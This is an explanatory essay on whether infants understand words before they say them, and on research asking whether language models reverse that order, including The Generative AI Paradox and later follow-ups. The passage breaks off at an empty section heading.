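# Understanding before speaking: the human order of comprehension and production, and whether language models reverse it

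## What children understand before they can say it

Children usually understand words before they say them. A one-year-old who says a dozen words may respond sensibly to four times as many, and adults still understand words that they never use. Some researchers hold that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reverse this pattern and produce good text that they cannot understand or judge. That would suggest that they think in an unfamiliar way. Other researchers have found that production is harder for models too. The disagreement matters because companies and laboratories use models to grade answers, often ones that other models wrote, and a system that writes better than it judges might be a poor grader.

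Comprehension means understanding language that someone else has produced. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from a response such as a look, a choice or an answer. Production means putting a meaning into words. Macmillan's *Language Development*, a textbook chapter, has nearly the same definitions and counts signing and writing alongside speech. For a language model, production means generating text in reply to a prompt, whether or not the model had a meaning to express.

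Evaluation, or judging, means deciding whether a piece of language or an answer is correct or appropriate, which is a narrower task than comprehension. A person can understand an answer about tax law without knowing whether it is right. A judge can also score well without understanding anything. If 80% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves all of them is right 80% of the time. A judge's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of correct answers, called the base rate.

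The comprehension-production gap is the difference between what a speaker, child or model can understand and what it can produce. People who say that comprehension "comes first" may be making a claim about order (which ability appears earlier), level (which ability scores higher at a given time) or dependence (whether one ability requires the other). Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. A baby's first tooth usually arrives months before the first word, but this order does not mean that talking requires teeth. Similarly, an adult may be better at recognising rare words than at recalling them, decades after learning to do both, and that difference in level does not show which ability appeared first.

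A language model develops very differently from a child. Its developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model on the single task of assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. To generate text, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. Further training on example conversations and ratings of replies turns the model into an assistant.

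The same model then both answers questions and judges answers. To get a judgment, a user types a question together with somebody's answer and asks whether the answer is right. The model generates its "yes" or "no" by predicting tokens, as it does when answering a question. A model used this way is called a judge model. Researchers call a request for a judgment about language itself, such as whether a sentence is acceptable, a metalinguistic prompt. In either case, the evidence of understanding is usually generated text, whereas an infant can show understanding without making a sound.

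### Looking at the named picture

Most children say their first words around their first birthday. Bergelson and Swingley (2012), in *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, tracked the eye movements of 33 infants and found evidence that they understand words months before that. This challenged the usual view, held for decades, that children learn word meanings only a little before they speak, and that infants under about nine months learn the sounds of their language but not its vocabulary.

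Each infant sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen. The parent heard a recorded sentence over headphones, such as "Look at the apple", and repeated it aloud so that the infant heard it in a familiar voice. On some trials the screen showed two pictures, one food-related and one of a body part, such as a banana and some hair. On others it showed a single scene, such as a face or a table with food, and the parent named one thing in it.

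Infants prefer some pictures to others whatever anyone is saying, so simply counting looks would be misleading. Bergelson and Swingley instead measured how much looking at the same picture changed with the word. For example, they took the share of looking that went to the hair when the parent said "hair" and subtracted the share that went to it when the parent said "banana". An infant who knows neither word should average zero. Of the 33 infants, 26 scored above zero, and the mean difference was 0.074, or about seven percentage points. The six- and seven-month-olds scored above chance on their own, so the result did not depend on the older babies. In the scenes, 22 of the 33 infants looked more at the named thing after hearing its name than before, although the average across the 16 words narrowly missed statistical significance.

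No parent reported that their child said any of the tested words. Most also didn't realize their child understood the words. When given a checklist of 395 words, parents' most common response was that the child knew none.

Seven points is a small effect, measured across the group, and Bergelson and Swingley warn that their design cannot establish which words a particular infant knew. In *Early Word Comprehension in Infants* (2014), they obtained the effect again with new words and with video clips instead of photographs, testing 49 infants aged 6 to 16 months. Other laboratories have had more trouble reproducing it.

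Kartushina and Mayor (2019), in *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants*, registered a plan in advance and tested 50 infants in Oslo on eight pairs of familiar pictures. In the planned analysis, the infants showed no knowledge of the words, with an average difference score of −0.005.

Kartushina and Mayor also suspected that the American infants might have relied on a crude match between a very familiar sound and a very familiar sight. In six of the eight American pairs, parents use one word much more often than the other; "hair" turns up about four times as often as "banana" in speech to children. When Kartushina and Mayor reanalysed the American data, they found larger effects in the pairs with larger mismatches in frequency, with a correlation of 0.71, though across only eight pairs.

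They had built this idea into the Norwegian experiment. In half of their pairs, parents use one name at least seven times as often as the other, and in the rest the names are closer in frequency. In an unplanned analysis with 20 extra infants, the eight- and nine-month-olds did look at the named picture, but only when the two names differed widely in frequency. Frequency alone did not explain this, because hearing a common word that named neither picture, such as "water" when the pictures showed a car and a couch, did not draw infants' looks to the picture with the common name, the car. Kartushina and Mayor interpret these results, which come from about twenty infants, to mean that the links between word and object exist by eight or nine months but are weak, and that infants need an additional cue to reveal them.

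Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021) report similar results for German in *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations in German-Learning 6- to 14-Month-Olds*. The 42 infants they tested showed no overall preference for the named picture, but did better when the two pictures' names differed in frequency.

Six months is therefore an optimistic date. Some of the conflict may come from task demands, which are difficulties created by the test rather than by the ability it is meant to measure. The American infants heard their own parent, while the Norwegian and German infants heard a stranger. Infants are also hard to test. Bates (1993), in *Comprehension and Production in Early Language Development*, describes children under two as "often (very often) unwilling to cooperate". She reports that at 13 months, different laboratory tests of word comprehension correlated with one another at only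 about 0.10 to 0.50, compared with 0.50 to 0.75 for tests of word production. Comprehension tests that correlate this weakly will often miss real knowledge. She adds that a comprehension test depends on what an adult tells the child to do, while a production measure depends on what the child chooses to do, so comparing the two tends to underestimate comprehension.

The claim that understanding comes before speech doesn't depend on understanding starting at six months. Bergelson (2020), in *The Comprehension Boost in Early Word Learning*, puts the beginnings of word understanding at about six to nine months and the first spoken words just before the first birthday. The Norwegian study alone would still put understanding at eight or nine months, a little ahead of speech. The German result is harder to reconcile with the claim, since some of those infants were old enough to be talking. But performance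 in Bergelson's laboratory data stays low through the first year and then improves sharply at 12 to 14 months, so a null result in a sample of mostly younger infants is not very surprising. Early understanding also doesn't seem to require a parent who talks to the baby all day. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, found that infants in Tseltal-speaking Mayan families knew common nouns, as well as greeting terms that they could only have picked up by overhearing.

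Looking methods also work for sentences. Bates describes experiments by Roberta Golinkoff and Kathy Hirsh-Pasek in which toddlers heard "Big Bird is hugging Cookie Monster" while one screen showed that scene and another showed Cookie Monster doing the hugging. Children looked at the matching screen for several kinds of phrase and sentence weeks or months before producing them. Bates thought this settled an old argument about whether children understand sentences before they produce them, but noted that only about two thirds of the children in each study showed the pattern.

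Mandarin is a harder case because it has a construction, marked by the word *ba*, in which the object comes before the verb. Speakers can also put the object at the front of the sentence, roughly as in "the duckling, the bunny *ba* it caught". A child who assumed that the first animal mentioned was the one acting would think the duckling caught the bunny. Zhu and Gavarró (2025), in *Early acquisition of complex syntax in Mandarin-speaking infants*, played such sentences to 24 infants with an average age of 17.5 months, using an invented verb for putting a colander on someone's head. The infants looked longer at the correct scene even when the animal acted on came first in the sentence. In recordings, Mandarin-speaking children produce *ba* sentences as they approach their second birthday.

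### Asking the parents

An eye-tracking study covers between two and sixteen words, so to measure a whole vocabulary, researchers ask the parents. They usually use the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory, or CDI, a long list of words on which a parent marks those the child understands and those the child says. The infant form, *Words and Gestures*, by Fenson, Marchman and colleagues, opens with signs of understanding that come before speech, such as turning when someone calls the child's name or looking around on hearing "there's mommy". Then come 28 phrases ("Give me a kiss") and the word list, which had 396 entries when Bates described it. The instructions can be quite detailed. A *CDI questionnaire* from the UK Data Service's archive gives the example of a child who understands both "dog" and "doggy" but says only "doggy".

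According to Bates, who helped develop the CDI, its designers learned from experience to ask about what the child does now, to ask about abilities new enough for parents to keep track of, and to let parents recognise words on a list, since they are bad at recalling them unprompted. To answer the objection that parents overstate their children's abilities, Bates pointed to 27 infants whom she and her colleagues had followed from 10 to 28 months. Parents' reports of comprehension at 13 months predicted scores on a standard picture-vocabulary test at 28 months, with a correlation of 0.56, while the laboratory comprehension test at 13 months predicted none of the later comprehension scores.

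The gap in these reports is large. In detailed interviews, the forerunner of the CDI, parents reported that Bates's infants understood an average of 48 words at 13 months and said 12. *The Natural Language Environment of 9-Month-Old Infants in Sweden* used the Swedish checklist, filled in by 78 families, and Zhu and Gavarró collected the Mandarin checklist for the younger half of their sample.

| Children | Age | Words understood (average) | Words said (average) | Source |
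| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78 learning Swedish | 9 months | 22 | 0.6 | *The Natural Language Environment of 9-Month-Old Infants in Sweden* |
| 27 learning English | 13 months | 48 | 12 | Bates |
| 12 learning Mandarin | 13–16 months | 42 | 9 | Zhu and Gavarró |

Individual children vary enormously around these averages. One Swedish nine-month-old reportedly understood 119 words and at least one other understood none.

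Bergelson trusts parents' reports of comprehension less than Bates did. On parent checklists, comprehension rises steadily from 8 to 18 months, without the jump that eye tracking detects at 12 to 14 months. She thinks eye tracking is more accurate, because parents have to infer understanding from behaviour and differ in how they do it. Context can also help a child respond correctly while knowing few of the words, as when someone at the front door says "Get your shoes" and points at them. Such hints could lead parents to overcount the words a child understands, which would exaggerate the gap between comprehension and production.

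Bates found that parents can keep track of comprehension only until the child is about 16 months old, after which they give up and say that the child seems to understand everything. The form for toddlers therefore covers only the words a child says. Zhu and Gavarró reported that their older infants, aged 17 to 21 months, said 67 words on average, but they had no figure for how many words these infants understood.

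The scoring has a more serious limit. Totals such as 48 and 12 don't show whether the spoken words are among the understood ones. Finding out requires item-level analysis, which compares two abilities on the same individual words or questions. The Oxford CDI, a British version of the checklist, counts a word as produced only if the child also understands it. If a toddler sings every word of a nursery rhyme without knowing what a "tuffet" is, the form doesn't record that word. The number of spoken words can therefore never exceed the number of understood words, so the form can measure how far comprehension exceeds production but can't detect the reverse. Some researchers attribute speech without understanding to language models, and a checklist of this kind would miss it in a child.

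Direct tests that score the two abilities separately do not have this defect. Kunene Nicolas and Ahmed (2016), in *Lexical development of noun and predicate comprehension and production in isiZulu*, gave picture cards to 36 South African children between about two and three years old. To test comprehension, the researcher asked the child to pick out a particular card. To test production, the researcher asked the child to name what was on a card. A child could have named more than she could pick out, but comprehension scores were higher at every age, both for nouns and for what the researchers call predicates (actions, places and qualities such as "big").

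For *Production Is Only Half the Story* (Alcock, 2017), interviewers in Kenya went through a list of 292 words with the families of 208 children aged 8 to 20 months who were learning Kiswahili or Kigiriama. The study used interviews because many families could not have used a written form. An earlier check with 17 children had found that parents' reports about particular words agreed, at least roughly, with how the children did when tested on them. Verbs made up 12 or 13 of the 50 words that children most commonly understood, but only one of the 50 they most commonly said. The children's spoken vocabulary therefore had a different make-up from the vocabulary they understood, and was not simply a copy of it delayed by a few months. Alcock suspects this is because adults expect an action when they ask a small child to do something, but a name when they ask the child to say something.

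The largest survey, published by Bornstein and Hendricks in 2012, covered more than 100,000 children in sixteen developing nations. Over the whole sample, comprehension exceeded production only slightly, far less than the fourfold gap at 13 months. Both abilities levelled off at about the age of five. The correlation between them was positive in every country but on average no more than small to medium, so a child who was well ahead in one was often only somewhat ahead in the other. The long delay between understanding a word and saying it is a feature of early childhood. Bergelson illustrates this with a kindergartener who is shown a new creature called a blicket and can answer straight away, "I like blickets!"

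Exceptions to the general pattern include children who produce some grammatical forms correctly before they pass tests of understanding them, and people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which speech can be strikingly fluent. For single words in the second year of life, though, evidence from children's looking behavior, parents' reports and picture-card tests consistently indicates that comprehension comes before production.

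In 1960 Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a boy who called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". When an adult asked, "Is this your fis?", he said no. When asked whether it was his fish, he agreed: "Yes, my fis." He could hear a difference that he could not make, and he rejected the adult's mispronunciation, so he was evaluating speech as well as comprehending it. However, children in this position sometimes do pronounce the two sounds differently, by a margin too fine for adults to notice, so the boy may have believed that he was saying "fish" all along. In a similar case in American Sign Language, a toddler signed "water" with the wrong handshape, saw from the adult's reply that it had been understood as "eat", and corrected her hand.

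### Why saying lags behind understanding

The boy with the fish suggests that motor control is one reason children understand words before they can say them. To say "fish" a child has to coordinate tongue, lips and breath within a fraction of a second, while to understand it he only has to listen. Kunene Nicolas and Ahmed treat it as widely accepted that children begin with comprehension while the motor and cognitive abilities needed for production develop later. Rico, a border collie who appears in Macmillan's chapter, knew more than 200 words and fetched toys by name, though no amount of learning would have let him say one. His case shows that some understanding of words can exist without any production.

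Clumsy articulation can't explain everything, because adults articulate well and still understand more words than they use. In adults, difficulty retrieving words is a likelier cause. A speaker has to recall a word's sound, while a listener is given the sound and has to find the meaning. When a name is on the tip of your tongue, for example, you can't recall it but recognize it as soon as someone else says it. The CDI makes use of the same difference in parents by having them tick words on a list instead of filling in a blank.

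Brain recordings hint that understanding words and saying them are partly separate abilities. Bates cites work by Debra Mills and colleagues, who recorded electrical activity at the scalp while children aged 13 to 20 months listened to words. The response to a familiar word had a different shape and a different distribution over the head when the child could also say that word, even though the children were only listening. Bates took this to mean that different brain systems are at work. Learning to say a word may also change how a child hears it. Bergelson has a related idea about the jump in comprehension after the first birthday, which begins at about the time children start to talk. She suggests that producing a few words may teach a child what words are for, which then improves understanding. Nobody had tested this when she wrote. If she is right, we can infer little about whether one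 ability depends on the other from the order in which they appear, because understanding would come first but some of its later growth would still depend on speech.

Another cause has less to do with children than with tests, and it would apply to any system that has to choose. In a comprehension test the child chooses among a few pictures. To produce a word she has to choose among all the words she knows. The effect of this on scores is easy to underestimate, so here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that the child's partial knowledge gives the right item a weight of 4 and every rival a weight of 1, and that she picks each item with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. With $n$ items to choose from, the probability of a correct choice is

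$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{4}{4 + (n - 1)}$$

If a child favours the right item over any single rival by four to one, she will choose it from 4 pictures 4/7 of the time, or 57%, and from 101 words 4/104 of the time, or about 4%. Her knowledge is the same in both cases, but a tester who saw only the scores, which differ by more than 50 points, might well conclude that she understands the word but has not learned to say it. To name the thing correctly 57% of the time, she would have to favour the right word over each rival by about 133 to one.

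Correcting for chance doesn't solve the problem. Blind guessing is right 25% of the time with 4 pictures and about 1% of the time with 101 words, so the child does a little over twice as well as chance at pointing and nearly four times as well as chance at naming. By that measure she is better at production. A language model's probabilities are calculated with the same kind of division, but over many thousands of tokens instead of 101 words, so the number of options also affects comparisons between a model's tasks.

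Making the wrong picture more similar to the right one can lower accuracy as much as adding more wrong pictures. If the imaginary child sees only two pictures, but the wrong one has a weight of 3 because it resembles the right one, she is back at 57%. Real infants behave somewhat like this. In studies that Kartushina and Mayor review, six-month-olds who can tell a food from a body part fail when both pictures come from one category, such as a book and a ball, which are both toys. An infant with only a vague idea that "banana" has to do with eating can still tell which picture is the banana when the other shows hair.

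Comprehension tests measure more than elimination. If toddlers succeeded by silently naming the two pictures and waiting to hear one of those names, a picture with two possible names should be harder for them. In *Young Toddlers’ Word Comprehension Is Flexible and Efficient*, Bergelson and Swingley (2013) tested this with 77 children of about 21 months, using pictures such as a cup of juice, which could be called "cup" or "juice". The children found these as quickly and accurately as pictures with only one likely name, such as an apple. They seem to search their whole vocabulary when they hear a word, just as they must when they speak, although their response is limited to the pictures on the screen.

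The wording of a question can narrow the possible responses further. In isiZulu, verbs carry prefixes that agree with the noun. When Kunene Nicolas and Ahmed tried out neutral questions without these prefixes on adults, the adults found them confusing and put the prefixes back in, so the researchers used them. A child who hears "Show me the person who is running" can therefore rule out every card without a person on it before understanding the verb. She doesn't get this help from a prefix when she has to name an action herself.

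## The case that language models reverse the human order

The claim that language models reverse the human order comes mainly from experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. Both could write a polished story in seconds and then answer a simple question about it incorrectly. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens because developers train models directly to reproduce text, including text by experts, so a model may learn to produce such text without first learning to understand it. People, by contrast, nearly always need a basic understanding of a subject before they can produce expert work in it, according to West and colleagues.

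West and colleagues open the paper with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand" and reply to it in their subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand". Both could be true, since Feynman treated being able to create something as a requirement for understanding it, not as proof. West and colleagues use "generation" to mean production, but their "understanding" is broader than comprehension because it includes picking the correct answer from a list, which is closer to evaluation.

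### A comparison with people

West and colleagues don't claim that a model must score lower at understanding than at generation. They claim that it understands less than we would expect of a person who generates equally well. In symbols,

$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(m_g, t) \implies u(\text{human}, t) - u(m_u, t) > \epsilon$$

Here $t$ is a task, $g$ is a score for generation and $u$ is a score for understanding. The model $m_g$ generates, and the model $m_u$ takes the test of understanding. These can be two different systems, although the first version of *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) used one symbol for both. In words, if a person and a model are equally good at generating, the person will be better at understanding by more than some margin $\epsilon$. West and colleagues want this margin to be "reasonably large" but never give it a value.

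Invented scores show how much the formula allows. Suppose a person and two models each write acceptable summaries 70% of the time, and the margin is 10 points.

| | Generation | Understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 70% | 95% |
| Model A | 70% | 80% |
| Model B | 70% | 55% |

Both models fit the hypothesis, since A is 15 points behind the person at understanding and B is 40 points behind. But only B writes better than it understands. Like the person, A understands better than it writes, though the gap is smaller. Anyone who cites the paradox as proof that models write better than they understand is assuming that real models are like B.

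Comparing models with people has the large advantage of controlling for the number of options. That number alone may explain the difference between a production score and a comprehension score, as the example of the child choosing among 4 pictures or 101 words showed. West and colleagues give people and models the same test of understanding, with the same options. If models match people at writing but fall behind them at choosing, the number of options can't be the reason.

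### Choosing the right answer

In what West and colleagues call selective evaluation, a model does the same task twice, once by writing an answer and once by choosing one. They used 500 examples from each of 13 datasets, which covered dialogue, reading comprehension, news summaries, common sense and logical inference. When the model wrote an answer, three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, voted on whether it was acceptable. When the model chose an answer, it had to pick the one the dataset counted as correct. Workers also did the choosing task.

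In one example, Austin has a rough day at work, goes to a bar and has a drink. When asked why, the model wrote that he probably wanted to relax and escape his frustrations for a while. Given the options "settle down", "go to the bar" and "order a drink", it chose "go to the bar", which repeats what Austin did without explaining it.

West and colleagues counted a dataset as support for the hypothesis if a model did at least as well as humans at generating and worse at choosing. They did not look for people who wrote exactly as well as the models, but assumed that such people would choose even better. Of the 13 datasets, 10 supported the hypothesis for at least one of the two models, and 7 for both. Workers also often preferred GPT-4's answers to the human ones, usually because GPT-4's were longer, more elegant or more informative.

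The human side of this comparison is weaker than it looks. The human generation score is the share of the datasets' own answers, written by people before the experiment, that the workers found acceptable. The human choosing score comes from majority votes among three other people. If each worker is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The models had no such vote. Under the settings in the published paper, the software also drew their answers at random according to their probabilities, so a model that gave the right option a probability of 80% would still choose a wrong one 20% of the time. The formula describes one person who both writes and understands, but the experiment compared a model with one group of people who wrote answers and another group who voted on them.

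The most striking result comes from XSUM, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. For this dataset and one of the dialogue datasets, West and colleagues created both easy and hard wrong options themselves. The easy ones were correct answers to other items, such as the summary of an unrelated article. To make the hard ones, they replaced up to two names in the source text with other names of the same type from the same text, then had GPT-4 write a response from the altered version. These read like proper summaries but had a detail or two wrong. GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time with easy options and 19% with hard ones, while people remained accurate with both.

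Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. Over 500 questions, a guesser would very rarely score as low as 19%, which suggests that something was drawing GPT-4 towards the wrong options. Part of the reason may be that the supposedly correct summaries are sentences journalists wrote to introduce the articles, and they often contain facts that the rest of the article lacks. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three annotators check 500 of these summaries. In 76.9%, all three marked at least one word as unsupported by the article or as misrepresenting it. One summary, for instance, correctly gave 2016 as the year of a London mayoral election, but the year appeared nowhere in the article.

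GPT-4's summaries of the altered articles probably contained fewer such additions, so a model choosing the summary best supported by the article might have rejected the journalist's sentence for that reason. GPT-4 had also written the wrong options, so any preference for its own style would have lowered its score further. West and colleagues don't discuss these possibilities, which can't fully explain the result, because people saw the same options and usually chose correctly, presumably by noticing the wrong names. But the 19% doesn't separate missing a wrong name from objecting to an unsupported detail, and only missing the name is clearly a failure of understanding.

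Six-month-olds, like machines, have trouble with similar options, and nobody concludes from this that they speak better than they understand. Still, the XSUM result shows that GPT-4 understood a long article much less precisely than its fluent summaries might suggest.

West and colleagues also found that, across the tasks, choosing scores rose more steeply with generation scores for people than for GPT-4, and they interpret this as a tighter link between the two abilities in humans. This is their most direct evidence about dependence, but the scoring may have created some of the link. Both human scores depend on whether workers agree with the same dataset answers. If a dataset contains many poor answers, workers will approve fewer of them and choose them less often, so both human scores fall. Poor dataset answers also lower GPT-4's choosing score, but not its generation score, which depends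 on answers GPT-4 wrote itself.

### Questions about their own text

A person can choose badly from a list for reasons that have little to do with understanding, so West and colleagues added a test that they compare to an oral examination. In this interrogative evaluation, a model writes something and then answers questions about it. With XSUM, for example, the model wrote an article to match a given summary, then had to pick the summary that fitted its article from the usual list. With a dialogue dataset, it wrote the conversation leading up to a given reply, then had to pick the reply. West and colleagues used only texts that human workers had judged correct, so that the model could not fail merely because it had written nonsense.

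GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often made mistakes when answering questions about texts they had written. Human workers were consistently more accurate on the same questions, even though they had not written the texts.

The formula requires a different human comparison, in which people answer questions about their own writing. West and colleagues decided not to collect this data because getting people to write the texts would have been complicated. They assumed that people would answer almost perfectly, which is plausible for a simple question about a short story but untested. The workers' results can't replace this assumption, because nobody knows how well those workers would have written. The experiment does show that ordinary readers understood the models' texts better than the models did.

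West and colleagues also questioned GPT-4 about a few stories by hand. In one, three friends spend years "saving money and sketching designs" before Bob, an architect, draws a plan for their house. When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 answered that he had sketched it once. The researchers looked for simple questions that GPT-4 would get wrong, so these examples don't show how common such errors are.

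Some of the errors are debatable. GPT-4 answered that the story suggested the friends put in the plumbing after the walls, the order in which the story mentions them. West and colleagues marked this wrong because plumbing normally goes in first. In another story, Sara "constantly discouraged their dangerous adventures", and GPT-4 answered that she had discouraged the treasure hunt. West and colleagues marked this wrong because the story never says so explicitly. GPT-4 lost credit once for sticking too closely to the text and once for going beyond it. Its contradictions are harder to excuse. For example, it answered that three scientists had studied blueprints before deciding to build a spaceship, and then that they had studied them because they were planning to build one.

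Free writing also leaves the choice of topic to the model, an advantage it loses when an examiner sets the questions. Bates made the same point about tests of toddlers.

An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this interpretation. West and colleagues gave GPT-4 rules for its writing, then asked it whether the result obeyed them. GPT-4 did well with loose rules. It often failed with strict ones, such as writing a ten-word sentence in which the third word is "soft", the seventh is "beach" and the tenth is "math", and it was often better at checking these sentences than at writing them. West and colleagues suggest that precise rules are easy to check but hard to follow. Whether GPT-4 was better at writing or at checking thus depended on how much freedom it had when writing.

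### Images

The paper extends the hypothesis to images, with Midjourney, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, as the generator. Midjourney produced four pictures for each description, and West and colleagues counted a success if workers judged that at least one matched. People and a second program, CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a piece of text, each chose the better match from two pictures.

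| Source of the descriptions | Midjourney makes a matching picture | CLIP chooses correctly | People choose correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO (captions of real photographs) | 85.0% | 85.6% | 92.9% |
| PaintSkill (objects, counts and positions) | 80.4% | 82.0% | 99.3% |
| T2ICompBench (complex combinations) | 71.2% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| DrawBench (rare words and difficult requests) | 62.6% | 78.6% | 100.0% |

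In every row, choosing scores higher than generating, as with the invented model A, although guessing would be right half the time. West and colleagues still count these results as support for their claim, because CLIP chose less accurately than people and because they assume that an average person could not make pictures as good as Midjourney's. As with the summaries, CLIP had the most trouble with subtle mistakes. OpenCLIP, a related program, scored about 100% when the wrong picture came from a different description, but only about 69% when the wrong picture was a flawed attempt at the same description.

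West and colleagues also had several programs answer 1,871 questions about pictures that Midjourney had made from 100 descriptions. People answered 96% to 98% correctly, depending on the source of the descriptions. The best version of a program called BLIP-2 scored between 85% and 91%, and Google's chatbot Bard between 56% and 74%. One of the programs denied that a picture of a blue pizza showed a pizza, but West and colleagues don't say which.

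None of these programs had made the pictures. West and colleagues used separate systems because image generators were worse at understanding than programs built for it, so the choice favoured the machines. It also means we can't judge Midjourney's understanding from CLIP's mistakes. The image results show that in 2023 machines made impressive pictures and were worse than people at interpreting them, but not that any single system produced what it could not understand.

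### Why writing might run ahead

West and colleagues suggest several causes but leave them for others to test. The most general is the training objective. A language model learns by reproducing text, so training rewards understanding only where it helps the model predict that text. Human learning probably involves more than reproducing what we hear and read.

This can't be a complete explanation, because a model predicts tokens whether it is writing a summary or answering a multiple-choice question. If training favours writing, the reason may be the training text, which presumably contains far more stories and articles than questions about whether one sentence in a story follows from another.

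A more specific suggestion is that a model imitates a medium rather than a person. Its training text has countless authors, so it learns what is typical of a news article or a fairy tale, perhaps at the expense of the details that one careful author would keep consistent. This fits the story of the house, which has the right tone and shape even though GPT-4 could not keep track of its details. The amount of text may also matter. An average person would need more than 32 years to read Wikipedia, and a model trained on so much text can sometimes reuse an existing solution where a person would have to work one out.

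The remaining suggestion is that developers may have chosen designs and training methods that favour generation because writing is hard for people, which makes machines that write valuable. If so, the gap partly reflects commercial priorities around 2023 and could shrink when those priorities change. West and colleagues mention different training objectives, limits on memorisation and stronger incentives for understanding as possible remedies.

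These explanations all start from the premise that people need understanding before they can produce expert work. To support it, West and colleagues cite three works on expertise and none on how children learn to talk. Becoming an expert is a different process from learning a first word. A medical student may spend years learning what a diagnosis means before making one, whereas a toddler understands "shoe" a few months before saying it, partly because saying it requires control of the tongue. The evidence from infants loosely fits the paradox, as another case in which people understand first, but it doesn't address whether production depends on understanding, as the premise claims.

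The experiments don't measure order. West and colleagues write that models "acquire" generation more effectively than understanding, but they tested finished models, which can show only how strong each ability is and perhaps whether one depends on the other. To find out which ability appears first, researchers would have to test one model repeatedly during its training.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) automatically measured the acceptability of text that a model generated at successive stages of training. The model began to write well-formed prose after between 5 and 13 billion tokens. Its scores on tests of school mathematics, science and common sense made no similar jump in that period, so fluent writing seems to develop separately from the abilities those tests measure. However, the tests require knowledge and reasoning as well as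 comprehension, and a model could fail a mathematics problem while understanding every sentence in it. The result is compatible with production coming before comprehension, but a test of whether the model understood the kind of sentences it was starting to write would be much better evidence.

### What became of the result

All the language results in *The Generative AI Paradox* come from the July to September 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. West and colleagues often found the paradox to be stronger in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-4, so they expected it to be stronger in weaker models. If they were right, it should have weakened as models improved, and we can't assume that the count of 10 datasets out of 13 holds for the models of 2026. The closest follow-ups changed the design, so they are informative about related questions but aren't strict replications.

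Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Can I understand what I create?*, developed the idea of testing a model on its own output. They might ask a model for a paragraph of exactly 56 words and then, in a separate conversation, ask it to count the words in that paragraph. If the model answered 63, it failed. Across seven such tasks, including facts, mathematics and computer code, GPT-4 averaged 0.31 out of 1.

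But the model in this example may have written 63 words and counted them correctly. In that case, its production failed and its comprehension was fine. Tan and colleagues' score can't distinguish a failure of production from one of comprehension, because it records only whether the request and the later answer agree. They also assumed that a truthful person would score almost 100%, without testing anyone. Some of their tasks, such as recalling the catalogue numbers of scientific papers, have little to do with understanding. And Llama 2 7B had the best average, 0.47, though it is a much smaller and weaker model than GPT-4, so it is doubtful that the score measures understanding at all.

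*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) has a cleaner design. A model writes several answers to a question, and the researchers score one at random to measure how well it generates answers. They then show the model all its answers and have it pick the best. Picking blindly would score the same on average as the random answer, so the number of options no longer distorts the comparison, and any ability to recognise a better answer should raise the score. The researchers concluded that models struggle to recognise their better answers. However, they generated the answers at a low temperature, which makes a model stick closely to the most probable tokens, so the answers were probably quite similar, leaving the model little to gain by choosing well. The test also has no human comparison, so it cannot confirm or refute West and colleagues' formula.

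*The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to models that grade answers. Later work on "Potemkin understanding" extended it to models that can explain a concept but not apply it.

The problem of separate image systems is now easier to address because developers build unified models, which both interpret and generate pictures. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that such a model can answer either in words or with a picture. For example, the model might be shown a person and have to say who he is or generate an image of him. Their results cover eleven systems and four kinds of question. In 40 of the 44 comparisons, the system answered more accurately in words, which Wang and colleagues count as understanding, than in pictures, which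 they count as generation. Three of the four exceptions involved following instructions to edit a picture.

Judged by level, then, most of these systems resemble the invented model A. Wang and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show whether a person who drew equally well would have understood more, which the formula requires.

Their results for individual questions are more favourable to West and colleagues. Bagel, an openly available model, answered 88% of the questions about world knowledge correctly in words, 59% correctly with pictures, and 52% correctly both ways. Of the questions it answered correctly with a picture, it also answered about 89% correctly in words. That is hardly better than its 88% for all the questions, so whether Bagel could draw an answer barely predicted whether it could state it. On about 6% of the questions it drew the right answer and stated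 a wrong one, which is the kind of production without understanding that West and colleagues had in mind. Some of these cases may be grading errors, since the model that graded the answers disagreed with human graders on 8% of a sample.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on new or corrected facts in only one form, words or pictures. This often had little effect on the other form, where outdated facts tended to remain. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compared more than 30 models and found that unified ones generally did worse at understanding pictures than their base models. In its review of recent work, *What Generation Knows* (2026) likewise describes little transfer from generation to understanding. If generating well required understanding, or reliably led to it, the two should be more closely connected.

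Some of the separation comes from how engineers build these systems. According to *GIR-Bench* (2025), many of them join a capable language model to a separate image generator through a narrow connection. The language model may correctly work out what the picture should show, but the image generator fails to use that information. A chatbot uses the same network to write a summary and to answer questions about it, so a narrow connection between two components can't explain its mistakes. Results about pictures therefore may not apply to chatbots.

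The more common claim about language models' level of ability is now the opposite of the one people often draw from the paradox. Researchers describe a "generation-verification gap", which *The Future of Facts* (2026) defines as models being better at checking outputs than at producing them. For factual questions, the paper compares this gap to the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. That difference is also a likely reason why adults understand more words than they use.

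## The case that production is harder for models too

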